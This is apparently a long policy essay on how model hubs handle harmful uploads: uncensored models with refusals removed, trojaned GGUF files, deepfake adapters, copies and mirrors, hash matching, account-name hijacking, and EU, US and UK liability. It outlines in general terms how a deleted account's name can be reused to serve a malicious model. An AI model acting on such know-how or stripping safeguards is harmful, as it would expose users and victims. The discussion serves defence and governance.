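Gating requires people to request access or accept conditions before they can download a model. On Hugging Face the uploader normally runs the gate, which suits a company that wants to know who has its model. Meta, for example, supplied a list of approved email addresses for Llama 2. Gating is not much use when the uploader is the problem. Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3 derivative has a gate that requires users to accept conditions. Gorwa and Veale found that Hugging Face did not verify the contact details people gave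 at the time of their study, and wondered whether such gates are "friction theatre".

A hub could run the gate itself for a few powerful models and check that each applicant works for, say, a security company or a university. This would be slow and would exclude hobbyists with good reasons for wanting the model. It would still be reasonable for a model that is useful to defenders but too dangerous for anonymous download, because a label would be too weak and removal would deny the model to defenders as well.

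### Handling a report about a model

If somebody reports that the uncensored version of Heron-Ward helps people write ransomware, the reviewer should first save copies of the files, the model card, the edit history and any outside pages that advertise the model as evidence. The reviewer can then scan the files and test the model against its parent.

Hugging Face's reporting system makes enforcement harder than it needs to be. According to the company's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The uploader can see the complaint at once and rewrite the model card before anyone has saved a copy. The discussion also shows other readers where to find the model. A woman who finds an adapter that generates her face has to say so in public. Some complaints arrive privately, but a private form should be the normal route for this kind of report.

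Reviewers can also miss the best evidence if they open only the reported file. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of an actress. The model's file name didn't indicate that it was for pornography, but it was in a directory full of models that clearly were.

If a model's files contain malware that could harm whoever downloads them, the hub should suspend the model first. PyPI has a good system for this: nobody can install a quarantined project and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024. They restored one, whose owner had corrected a breach of the rule against hidden code, and removed the rest. Early suspension for suspected malware therefore seems to do little harm to honest publishers.

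PyPI has considered quarantining a project automatically when two trusted researchers report it, or one trusted researcher and one other user. This would be a bad rule for uncensored models. Two independent reports of a trojan are good evidence of a trojan, but plenty of people object to all uncensored models, and from two of their reports a hub would learn only that the model is uncensored, which is already clear from its name.

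Heron-Ward has no malware, so it needs a dual-use review. The reviewer should ask what its parent can do, how well the parent's refusals held up, what Heron-Ward adds, and how its maker presents it. For a model with eight billion parameters and little skill at hacking, the answers will usually support leaving it up.

The words used to describe a model can mislead reviewers. "Offensive security" is the usual name for the lawful job of breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses, and GitHub has long hosted Metasploit, a collection of working exploits for people who do this job. A model built for crime can also have a bland name. The hub therefore needs enough reviewers who know the field. At an hour per model, one reviewer would need nearly four years to check the 6,500 tagged models, though grouping copies with their originals would shorten the work a good deal.

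The response should depend on what the review finds. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* lists the measures in Hugging Face's policy, which range from asking the uploader for changes to closing the account. A workable scale might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Files that attack the downloader | Suspend at once, then investigate |
| Signs that a model is for sexual images of children | Suspend, preserve the evidence and refer it to a body that may lawfully examine it |
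| Adapter for sexual images of a real person without consent | Remove |
| Refusals weakened by accident | Send the maker the test results and ask for a fix |
| Refusals removed from a weak model, neutral description | Label and leave up |
| Refusals removed from a strong model, neutral description | Delist, and put behind a gate that the hub runs |
| Model whose maker promotes it for crime | Remove, and review the account's other models |

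The most likely error with a scale like this is choosing a mild measure because it causes less argument. For example, labeling an adapter that makes fake nudes of a schoolteacher would not help her. Hubs can also be too severe, especially after bad publicity, and remove a security tool because a journalist asked about it. They may also remove a model with an alarming name but leave up a nearly identical one, which reviewing the maker's other uploads helps prevent.

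The uploader should then get a notice that gives the rule, the evidence and any change that would fix the problem. Hugging Face has done this for at least one Space. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owners that a private report had led the company to find offending pictures in the app's gallery. The owners could still edit the app, and no-mad offered to restore it once they had added guardrails or removed the material. This works well for a gallery, but if a notice about an uncensored model objects only to the model's description, the maker may just change the description. The notice should therefore say that the decision applies to the weights under any name. It should also leave out the hub's private test requests.

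Hosts handle appeals very differently. GitHub accepts them for up to six months and has a human decide each one. If the original reviewer would reject the appeal, a different member of staff reviews it independently. PyPI describes its moderation actions as permanent, with no basis for reversal, which is defensible for malware but would be harsh for a disputed model. Hugging Face takes complaints by email, and users in the EU who remain dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. An appeal that takes months may be little use to a model's maker, because a better base model will probably have replaced the disputed one by then.

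GitHub also allows appeals against a decision to take no action. This matters for harmful models because the uploader always knows about a removal and has a reason to contest it, while the people at risk from a model that stays up mostly don't know it exists. Researchers and journalists could appeal in their place if hubs published short reasons for their decisions. Hugging Face already has a public repository of takedown notices, but it covers requests from third parties. If Hugging Face had posted a few sentences there about the GLM-5.3 removal, other makers would have learned which rule Audnai broke, and everyone else would have had a way to ask why similar models were still available.

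## Removing a model and dealing with its copies

When a hub removes a model, it removes only the copy on its own servers. Package registries have the same problem with mirrors, which are copies of a registry that universities and companies run to give programmers faster downloads. In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) collected 4,669 malicious files from many sources. They searched 14 mirrors for the 2,035 PyPI packages among these files.

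Tsinghua University's mirror had 1,661 of the 2,035 packages, or 82%, and Tencent's had 67%. Those shares are probably too high, because the researchers took a package's code from a mirror when PyPI no longer had it, so a package that every mirror had deleted was unlikely to get into the sample. But Alibaba's mirror, also one of their sources, had only five. Mirrors evidently differ a great deal in how they handle removals. One reason, according to Guo and colleagues, is that a common mirroring program called Bandersnatch may not pass on deletions.

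For 622 of the 861 malicious packages with download records, the time from discovery to the last download was longer than the time from release to discovery. This is the source of the abstract's figure of over 72%, which the abstract presents in a way that suggests those packages stayed on mirrors for an extended period. The figure comes from download records, not from a check of mirrors, and it would include a package discovered two days after release and last downloaded three days after that. It is more telling that 40% of the packages still had downloads more than two months after discovery, though some of these must have come from researchers and mirroring programs.

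### Quarantine, withdrawal and deletion

A registry can quarantine a bad package instead of deleting it at once. On PyPI, a package's owner can also "yank" a single version, which makes installers skip it unless a project specifies that exact version.

| Measure | Someone installing the package for the first time | A project that asks for exactly the bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Gets nothing | Can't install it unless an administrator restores it |
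| Withdrawal of the version | Gets another version | Still gets the bad version |
| Deletion of the package | Gets nothing | Can't install it |

Withdrawal suits a release with an ordinary bug. It is the wrong response to malware, because some projects would keep installing it. None of these measures affects copies already installed.

Deleting a harmless package can do a lot of damage. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu fell out with npm over the name of his package kik, which a messaging company called Kik wanted. He deleted more than 250 packages in protest. One was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. Many projects failed to install because they depended on it through popular tools such as Babel, often without their developers' knowledge. Another programmer soon published a working replacement under the same name, but some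 projects needed the exact version Koçulu had deleted. npm restored that version within hours, and later restricted owners from deleting packages that others depend on.

Deleting a model usually breaks less, because fine-tunes and merges contain their own weights. But adapters would stop working for anyone who hadn't saved the base model, as would applications that download the model each time they start. Hubs could also let developers withdraw a version without deleting it. If the makers of Heron-Nurse found that training had weakened its refusals, they could withdraw that version and publish a corrected one. New users would get the corrected version, and a hospital that had tested the old one could keep using it while testing the new one.

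Hugging Face's warnings are weaker than any of these measures. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository of supposed image adapters whose files ran commands when loaded, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe by 5 May 2026, but anyone could still download it. A quarantine would have stopped the downloads during the investigation.

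### Copies on other hubs

In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, under pressure from payment processors that did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. It gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users had already started organising an archive on Discord, and some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

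The archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search of Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. They built a separate website where visitors could find links to the copies by searching for a model's name, its old Civitai address or its SHA-256 hash, the digital fingerprint that Civitai uses to identify each file.

Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to the models it had examined. By 24 July 2025 the company had removed some and left others up, including a video model of an actress, with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. It had not banned the few accounts that seemed to be responsible for much of the archive, and Transformer quickly found many more such models from those accounts. Nobody seems to have published a later count, so it is unclear how many of the 5,000 are still there.

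Hugging Face could have found these copies itself. 404 Media traced them using a list of all the deleted models and their hashes from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich. Hugging Face already computes the same kind of hash for large files, so it could check 50,000 of them with a simple database search. A person would still have to review the matches, because Hugging Face's policy does not ban likenesses as such. Two of the re-uploaded models, for example, depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people may want to mock.

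In the second case, the malicious GGUF file was still on Ollama in November 2026 after Hugging Face had disabled it. Ollama listed it as qwen3-1.7b-cyber, from the account timdedid, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen compared its SHA-256 hash with the one in Düzgün's analysis, and they matched. The comparison required only the manifest, a short list of the model's files and their hashes, not the model itself. Ollama could have made the same check as soon as Düzgün published the hashes.

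### Why exact hashes miss repackaged copies

Changing one byte of a file produces a completely different SHA-256 hash, so a hash can't show that two files are nearly the same.

Düzgün published a tool that removes hidden data from a GGUF file and writes a clean one with the same weights. The clean file gets a new hash, but a file that is still harmful can get one just as easily. When the account Mir2k changed the chat templates in its two models, the hashes changed, although the trojan was in both versions. Anyone who had downloaded the earlier version would find no match on a list that contained only the later hashes.

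A hub could also hash only the weights, not the template or anything else. This would catch more copies, but not those saved at lower precision or trained further. To find those, the hub would need to compare the weights themselves.

| What someone did to the model | Hash of the whole file | Hash of the weights only | Comparison of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed it or moved it to another hub | Match | Match | Match |
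| Changed the chat template inside a GGUF file | No match | Match | Match |
| Rounded it to lower precision | No match | No match | Usually a match |
| Trained it a little further | No match | No match | Usually a match |
| Merged it with another model | No match | No match | Often shows a relationship |

The broader methods can also catch models the hub didn't mean to block. One of Mir2k's uploads was named after an uncensored Qwen model from huihui-ai. If Mir2k reused those weights unchanged, as the name suggests, blocking every file with the same weights would also block copies without the trojan. A hub should therefore search for matching weights if it objects to the model's behaviour, but for the trojan itself if that is what it wants to remove.

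### A shared list for several hubs

A list for several hubs to share would therefore need more than hashes. Each entry should give the reason for the removal, the part of the file that caused it, the evidence, and the model's known parents and copies. The hubs would also have to measure weights the same way, for example by using Spanner with the same list of shared tokens.

Hubs have different rules, so an entry should not oblige all of them to remove a model. Automatic blocking makes sense for exact copies of confirmed malware, since hardly anyone would defend hosting them. For an uncensored model, the entry should only prompt each hub to make its own decision. Otherwise one hub's mistake, or its grudge against a competitor, could get a lawful model removed from every hub. If the first hub reverses its decision after an appeal, the others need to know.

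The list of malware hashes should be public so that people can check their own files, but hashes of deepfake adapters should be shared only among the hubs and the organisations that help victims. Anyone with the hash of a deleted Civitai model could enter it on the archive's website and get a link to a working copy, so a public list would help people find the models it was meant to suppress.

### Whether to target redistributors

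10a Labs argues that removing an uncensored model at its source does little, because copies remain elsewhere. Its best example is the account huihui-ai. If Hugging Face deleted all 192 of the account's originals, it would still host the roughly 1,800 copies made by other people, or 22% of all the copies in the census. The originals have some added value, since a full-precision model is a better starting point for further training than a compressed one. But most people who want to run the model on a laptop would hardly notice the original was gone.

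On the other hand, three redistributors account for 52% of the copies, which 10a Labs takes to mean that action against a few of them would affect more of the supply than action against the makers. How much harmless material a ban would remove depends on what else those accounts publish. 10a Labs gives the uncensored share of each account's output, and dividing the number of uncensored copies by that share gives the total number of models the account should have:

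| Account | Uncensored copies | Uncensored share | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 80% | About 3,600 |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 74% | About 1,300 |
| The third-largest redistributor | 364 | 6% | About 6,100 |
| mlx-community | 218 | 45% | About 480 |

The third row can't be right for an account with more than 26,000 models. The last row also looks wrong, since mlx-community is a group of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers. Perhaps 10a Labs divided by the number of models its searches collected from each account, not by the total number the account published. If so, the 80% for mradermacher is also much too high. If the account had 26,000 models, its uncensored share would be 11%.

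Banning the third-largest redistributor would remove about 70 other models for every uncensored one. Most repackaging serves people who want ordinary models. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, from just over 2,500 accounts. The uncensored copies in the census would make up only about 5% of that total, even if all of them were GGUF files.

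New accounts are also free, and converting a model takes little skill. The census found at least 1,011 accounts that had copied an uncensored model, and any of them could take over a banned account's work. A newcomer would have to build a following and request pages like those that bring users to mradermacher, but I doubt this would take long if demand remained.

Removal has had one real test, though nobody has measured the result. Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, and it isn't clear whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. The models included 936 uncensored copies, more than a tenth of the total. 10a Labs writes that these "continue to persist as downstream copies", but doesn't report checking. For each of the 936, a researcher could check whether another account still offers a copy of the same original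 at a similar precision. Banning redistributors achieves little if nearly all the copies have a substitute, but more than the critics expect if half don't.

Redistributors seem to be a good point of control for the few models that a hub decides to remove. The hub could require accounts with automated conversion to check a list of removed models before accepting a request, and to name the original on every copy. It could then find most existing copies from their records. 10a Labs failed to identify the base model for only 6.3% of the repositories it studied, and most of those were repackaged copies with no parent listed. The hub could fairly suspend a redistributor that ignored the list, but banning one for copying models that the hub allows would make no sense.

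### What happens to a deleted account's name

Removing a model can create a security problem if someone else can take its name. Software usually loads a model by its account and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account's name. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the same account and model name, and software that still used that name would download it.

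If the owner simply deleted the model, software that depends on it stops working, and somebody may notice before an attacker reuses the name. The danger is harder to see when the owner moves a model to a new account and then deletes the old account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and the software keeps working. If an attacker then registers the old account name and creates a model with the same name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model.

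Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered the name of one deleted account, uploaded a model containing a harmless demonstration attack, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of code projects on GitHub that referred to account names an attacker could register. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer existed and stopped customers from deploying them. But in September the researchers wrote that the underlying risk remained.

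The best fix is for a hub never to reissue a deleted account's name, at least if anyone has downloaded its models. npm often replaces a malicious package with a harmless placeholder, and a hub could do the same for models. This is especially important when the hub bans an account whose models many people use. The research concerned accounts that their owners had deleted, so it doesn't show whether Hugging Face also releases the names of banned accounts.

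Asking for one exact version of a model protects users here too. An attacker's repository would not contain that version, so the download would fail, which is inconvenient but safe. Companies can also keep their own copy, which Saraf and Balassiano recommend for sensitive systems. A private copy protects against sudden deletion too, but the company will go on using the model after a hub has removed it for a good reason, unless somebody there is watching for removal notices.

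### Copies that no hub controls

No hub can recall a file from a private computer. Disabling the five malicious repositories stopped new downloads from Hugging Face but did not remove the copies from the 2,428 earlier downloads. Cornelißen advises companies to look for these copies in model caches, internal registries and staff computers, and to search by hash in case someone has renamed a file. The hub can't easily help because many people download without logging in, but it could at least write to those who were logged in.

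Package managers deal with this somewhat better. During installation, for example, npm compares a project's packages with a list of known problems and warns the user of any matches. Programs that run models could similarly compare each file with a public list of malware before loading it. Users would have good reason to leave this check on for trojans, but it would be pointless for uncensored models because the people who chose them would turn it off.

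Some people are also preparing for removals by using BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* links to open models that it says "can never be taken down". Its list includes ordinary models from Microsoft and the research group LAION, as well as sexual and uncensored ones.

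LibreAGI is a smaller, members-only archive for models that its members think are most likely to disappear. According to PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), it had 33 entries on 30 November, of which 23 had no refusals and 30 belonged to the Qwen family. All the files matched their Hugging Face originals by hash. The originals were all still online and ungated the next day, so the archive was only a backup at that point.

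A torrent works only while someone shares the complete file or several people share all its pieces between them, so the promise that torrents live forever is too strong. LibreAGI gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy, which suggests that its organisers worry about losing models. People also need to apply or be invited to join. Still, once a few committed people have a popular model, a hub cannot stop them from passing it on.

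### What removal still achieves

Removal can still make a model harder to get and to find, and can discourage people from uploading more. The evidence for the first two effects is indirect. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and 404 Media found about a tenth of them on Hugging Face, despite an organised effort to save them. Others may have been on different sites or at addresses the archive hadn't listed, so more than a tenth probably survived. But someone who wants a deepfake of an actress must now know that the archive exists, which is a much bigger obstacle for a casual user than for a member of the Discord group. The disguised names also make it harder for the actress to find the model and complain.

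Ollama's popularity among the applications in the 10a Labs census suggests that removing a model from a convenient catalogue might reduce its use even if the file is available elsewhere. However, developers might switch to another uncensored model in the same catalogue.

Removing malware has a more obvious benefit, because victims don't go looking for another copy. The hub should also search for related uploads. Besides the fake Privacy Filter, The Hacker News reported six repositories under another account, anthfu, that used a similar script to install the same kind of password-stealing program.

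I have seen little sign of deterrence. The makers of the counterfeit Qwen2 models returned within days, and the accounts behind the Civitai archive stayed on Hugging Face even after journalists reported them. A suspension would probably worry an established redistributor with thousands of followers more than an attacker who can open a new account in minutes.

Civitai gave notice before removing models, which was fair to people with harmless ones, but 404 Media reports that archiving sped up after the announcement. A hub could instead disable downloads first and let owners retrieve their own files while they appeal. Other users would then have no notice period in which to copy the models, though this wouldn't help with copies made earlier and would be excessive for a minor breach.

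A hub could measure the effect of a removal by comparing downloads of the model's whole family with those of similar models that stayed up. Suppose Heron-Ward and its copies have 1,000 downloads a week, and after the hub removes the original the copies have 700. Over the same weeks, similar models fall from 1,000 to 900 as people move on to newer ones. The removal then reduced downloads by about

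(900 − 700) / 900 = 22%

and not by the 30% that a simple comparison suggests. The figure would miss torrents and other hubs, so it would be an upper estimate of the effect on total supply. Hugging Face presumably has the download records to do this for the GLM-5.3 derivative it removed in October 2026 and for Triangle104's 936 copies.

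## Deciding who is legally responsible

A hub can remove a model under its own rules without determining whether anyone has broken the law. A regulator or a victim's lawyer has to determine that, and also whom to hold responsible when several people contributed to the harm.

Suppose a company publishes Kestrel, an open-weight image model. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to turn photographs of clothed people into realistic nudes, and uploads the result to a hub as Kestrel-Bare. The hobbyist also builds an app that runs on the hub's machines and lets visitors use the model in a browser. A visitor gives the app a photograph of a colleague and gets back a fake nude.

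### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned some of the AI systems that make such pictures. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban was not among the amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, and the Council, which represents the member governments, first added it in March 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* records a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

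Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains two new prohibitions. One covers realistic pictures, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

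*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* collects the law's explanatory notes, which guide courts but do not bind them. Under these notes, the ban on non-consensual material excludes cartoonish pictures and partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. It also excludes brightening an existing nude or changing its background, because the person is no more exposed than before.

Most companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion risks up to €70 million.

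### The original developer and "reasonable" safeguards

The Act prohibits a company from putting a system on the EU market if the system's purpose is to make the banned material. Kestrel has a general purpose, so its developer breaks the law only if users can get the banned material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without "significant technical modification", and the developer has failed to provide reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

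*The 47 recitals* gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The developer also has to consider foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards.

Only some of these safeguards survive the release of the weights. Data cleaning and refusal training affect the weights, so every copy of Kestrel starts with them. A filter supplied as separate code is much weaker, because anyone who runs Kestrel at home can delete it, and the developer never sees the prompts. The recitals make some allowance for this. When people get around a safeguard, the developer's response has to be reasonable for the way it distributed the system, such as an open-source release. Kestrel's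 developer can't recall the old weights, but it could publish a corrected version and stop offering the faulty one.

The developer may also be responsible for what Kestrel-Bare does, depending on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Further training probably qualifies. Adapters are harder to classify. Making one takes some skill, but anyone can then use it by downloading a small file and loading it with the base model. If loading an existing adapter is not a significant modification, almost any popular open image model could fail the first half of the test, because people have made thousands of sexual adapters for these models.

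That reading would go too far, since the recitals state that the ban should not stop developers from improving their systems' ability to make images. It would be more sensible to judge Kestrel by what it does without anyone else's adapter. Some developers would probably still need to change their systems, because seven of the nine leading image-editing apps that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face undressed a person in response to a plain request.

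The European Commission may settle some of this. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it published draft guidelines the day the ban took effect and will accept comments until 8 January 2027.

### The hobbyist who altered the model

The hobbyist made Kestrel-Bare to undress people in images, so safeguards are irrelevant. The Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under the ban. The hobbyist might still have two defences.

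The ban applies to AI systems, but Kestrel-Bare is only a model. The AI Act treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. The hosted app is plainly a system, but a file of weights may not be.

*EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish article critical of the ban, gives two different answers on whether the ban covers sharing model weights. It first says that the ban does not obviously cover distributing weights alone. It later says that anyone who fine-tunes an open model or makes an adapter in order to undress people is the provider of a banned system, and that sharing the weights in the EU is illegal. The first answer fits the text of the ban better, but a regulator could reply that a file which works in a standard program with no further effort is effectively a system.

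The hobbyist could also argue that no business was involved. The Act bans placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Giving a product away counts as placing it on the market, but only "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist who sells custom models would probably meet that definition, but one who uploads them for fun might not.

Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to a "deployer" for first use, or for the supplier's own use. But people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, and they presumably make up most of the app's visitors. A court may well read these terms broadly, because a narrow reading would let many makers of undressing tools escape the ban. Until a court does so, prosecutors may find national criminal law easier to use.

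EU criminal law on child abuse material is likely to become clearer. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an association of hotlines that take reports of such material, describes a provisional agreement of June 2026 to update these laws. The new rules would address AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce the material, so they are aimed at people who modify models as well as those who build them. The EU still has to adopt the agreement formally, and member states then have to write it into national law.

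The AI Act's ban on this material does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which can cover authorised testing of whether a system complies. An examiner would still need to confirm that the defence exists in their own country before running a suspect model.

### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

A separate part of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a provider too if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

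A common estimate for the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose that Heron, the invented chat model with eight billion weights, learned from 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If the hospital group trained Heron-Nurse on 100 million tokens, the fine-tuning took about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 50,000 times below the threshold.

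| Change to Heron | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Merging it with another model | No training | None |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.002% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |

A graphics card that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 167,000 hours to reach the threshold. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $330,000, and hardly any hobbyist will spend that much.

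Developers don't always publish how much computing they used. If the modifier can't find out or estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10²³ operations. The Heron-Nurse fine-tune would still be about 7,000 times too small to reach it.

A family of models can also change a great deal without any single modifier reaching the threshold. Llemma, for example, was fine-tuned from a model that was itself fine-tuned from Llama 2. The two steps together took more than a third as much training as Llama 2 itself, but neither step did alone.

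The threshold is a reasonable way to spare people who make small changes from paperwork, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. Someone can remove a model's refusals with very little training, or merge in a harmful model without any training. The ban on abusive systems, by contrast, applies regardless of how much computing was used.

A modifier can also acquire duties by changing a system's purpose. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that a business that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, may become the provider of a high-risk system. Someone who fine-tuned Heron on 100 million tokens to rank job applicants would not be exempt just because they did so little training. Most of the duties for such uses begin in December 2027.

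### The hub under EU law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out. Governments can't require it to monitor everything it stores. The AI Act leaves these protections in place.

A complaint gives the hub knowledge only if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint about the Kestrel-Bare app would probably meet that standard if it linked to an advertisement promising to undress anyone. A complaint about Kestrel itself probably wouldn't, because the hub would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable and adequate. The law therefore puts much more pressure on hubs to remove openly advertised tools than to remove general models with weak safeguards.

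Hugging Face would normally lose its protection for a particular app only if it knew about illegal content or activity involving that app. It saw the AI Forensics findings before publication, so it knew that many image apps lacked filters, but that general awareness isn't enough either.

The protection fits a stored model better than a hosted app. The hub merely stores the weights and code that the hobbyist supplied, but its own machine produced the fake nude. The hub could answer that its machine only ran the hobbyist's program, as any web-hosting company's would. That argument is weaker if the hub recommended the app to visitors. In a 2011 case between L'Oréal and eBay, the EU's highest court held that a marketplace can lose a host's protection by actively promoting its users' offers.

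The AI Act's ban might apply directly to the hub if the hub offered the app under its own name, since it could then be the provider. A hub that only passes on someone else's system looks more like what the Act calls a distributor. The ban applies when a system first becomes available on the EU market, so it doesn't clearly cover a distributor later in the chain.

Early enforcement has focused on companies other than model hubs. On 2 December the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing apps through their services. The Commission didn't mention Hugging Face in its announcement, but it said that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, so somebody may bring a case against a hub without waiting for the Commission to act.

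### The user

The user seems the easiest person to blame, because they chose the photograph and asked for the nude. The AI Act bans using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, even if the user had to get around good safeguards, but the ban doesn't cover accidental results.

Alexandersson appears to be wrong in writing that the ban also covers private individuals, including someone who makes such a picture on a computer at home. The text in Osborne Clarke's copy exempts people from its obligations when they use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". A photographer who made fake nudes for sale would be covered, but the person who tormented the colleague probably isn't.

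National criminal law has to fill the gap, and it varies by country. Alexandersson lists unlawful breach of privacy and defamation among the Swedish offences that might apply. When AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* was published, Germany had no separate offence for non-consensual sexual deepfakes, though the German justice ministry was drafting one. A 2024 EU directive gives every member state until June 2027 to criminalise making such pictures and then publishing them, if that is likely to cause serious harm. A user who makes a picture but never shows it to anyone could fall outside the directive.

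### The United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services more strongly than the EU's rules do. In general, US courts can't treat a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, even if the service knew about it. This should protect a hub from most civil claims over the Kestrel-Bare file. Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property.

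The hub's protection is less clear for the hosted app, because Section 230 doesn't cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The hub can argue that the user and the hobbyist created the fake nude and that it only rented out a computer. A plaintiff can argue that the hub helped create the picture, since it came from the hub's hardware. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might not be protected, but his remark wasn't a ruling, and it concerned companies that run their own AI. A hub running thousands of other people's apps has a better case for protection than those companies do.

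The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host user content to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

The removal rule applies to pictures, not to the tools that make them. If the page for Kestrel-Bare displayed a fake nude of a real woman as a sample, she could ask the hub to remove it, assuming the hub counts as a covered platform. Her request wouldn't oblige the hub to remove the model's weights. The colleague in the example couldn't report a picture until the user published it.

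Copyright holders can use takedown notices against files other than pictures. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host avoids liability for users' infringements if it removes material after a proper notice, and the uploader can file a counter-notice to have it restored. In March 2023, Meta used such a notice to get GitHub to remove a program that downloaded leaked weights of Meta's first Llama model.

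An artist who finds a model trained on her paintings has a harder case, because she has to show that the model infringes her copyright. European courts have disagreed about similar questions. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. The decisions concerned different models and different national laws, so a hub can't safely treat either one as a general rule about weights.

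On 30 July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face who it considers responsible. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites the AI Forensics audit. She asked what review an image-editing app goes through before it becomes public, how many apps the company had found that could make non-consensual images, and how many it had removed. She also asked what role Hugging Face, the app's operator, the model's developer and any outside service each had in preventing misuse.

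Hassan also asked about Hugging Face's reported statement that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. The company may be right that no single filter fits every app, but it could require a filter only in apps that edit photographs of people, which is a much smaller job. She asked for answers by 20 August, but the letter did not legally compel the company to reply.

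### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK has gone further than the US in targeting tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. Its definition includes "any information in electronic form", so a prosecutor wouldn't have to argue that an adapter is a complete AI system. Someone could commit the offence by downloading such an adapter, even if they never ran it.

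The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The user in the Kestrel example could therefore be guilty there without publishing anything. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban the tools used to undress people in pictures.

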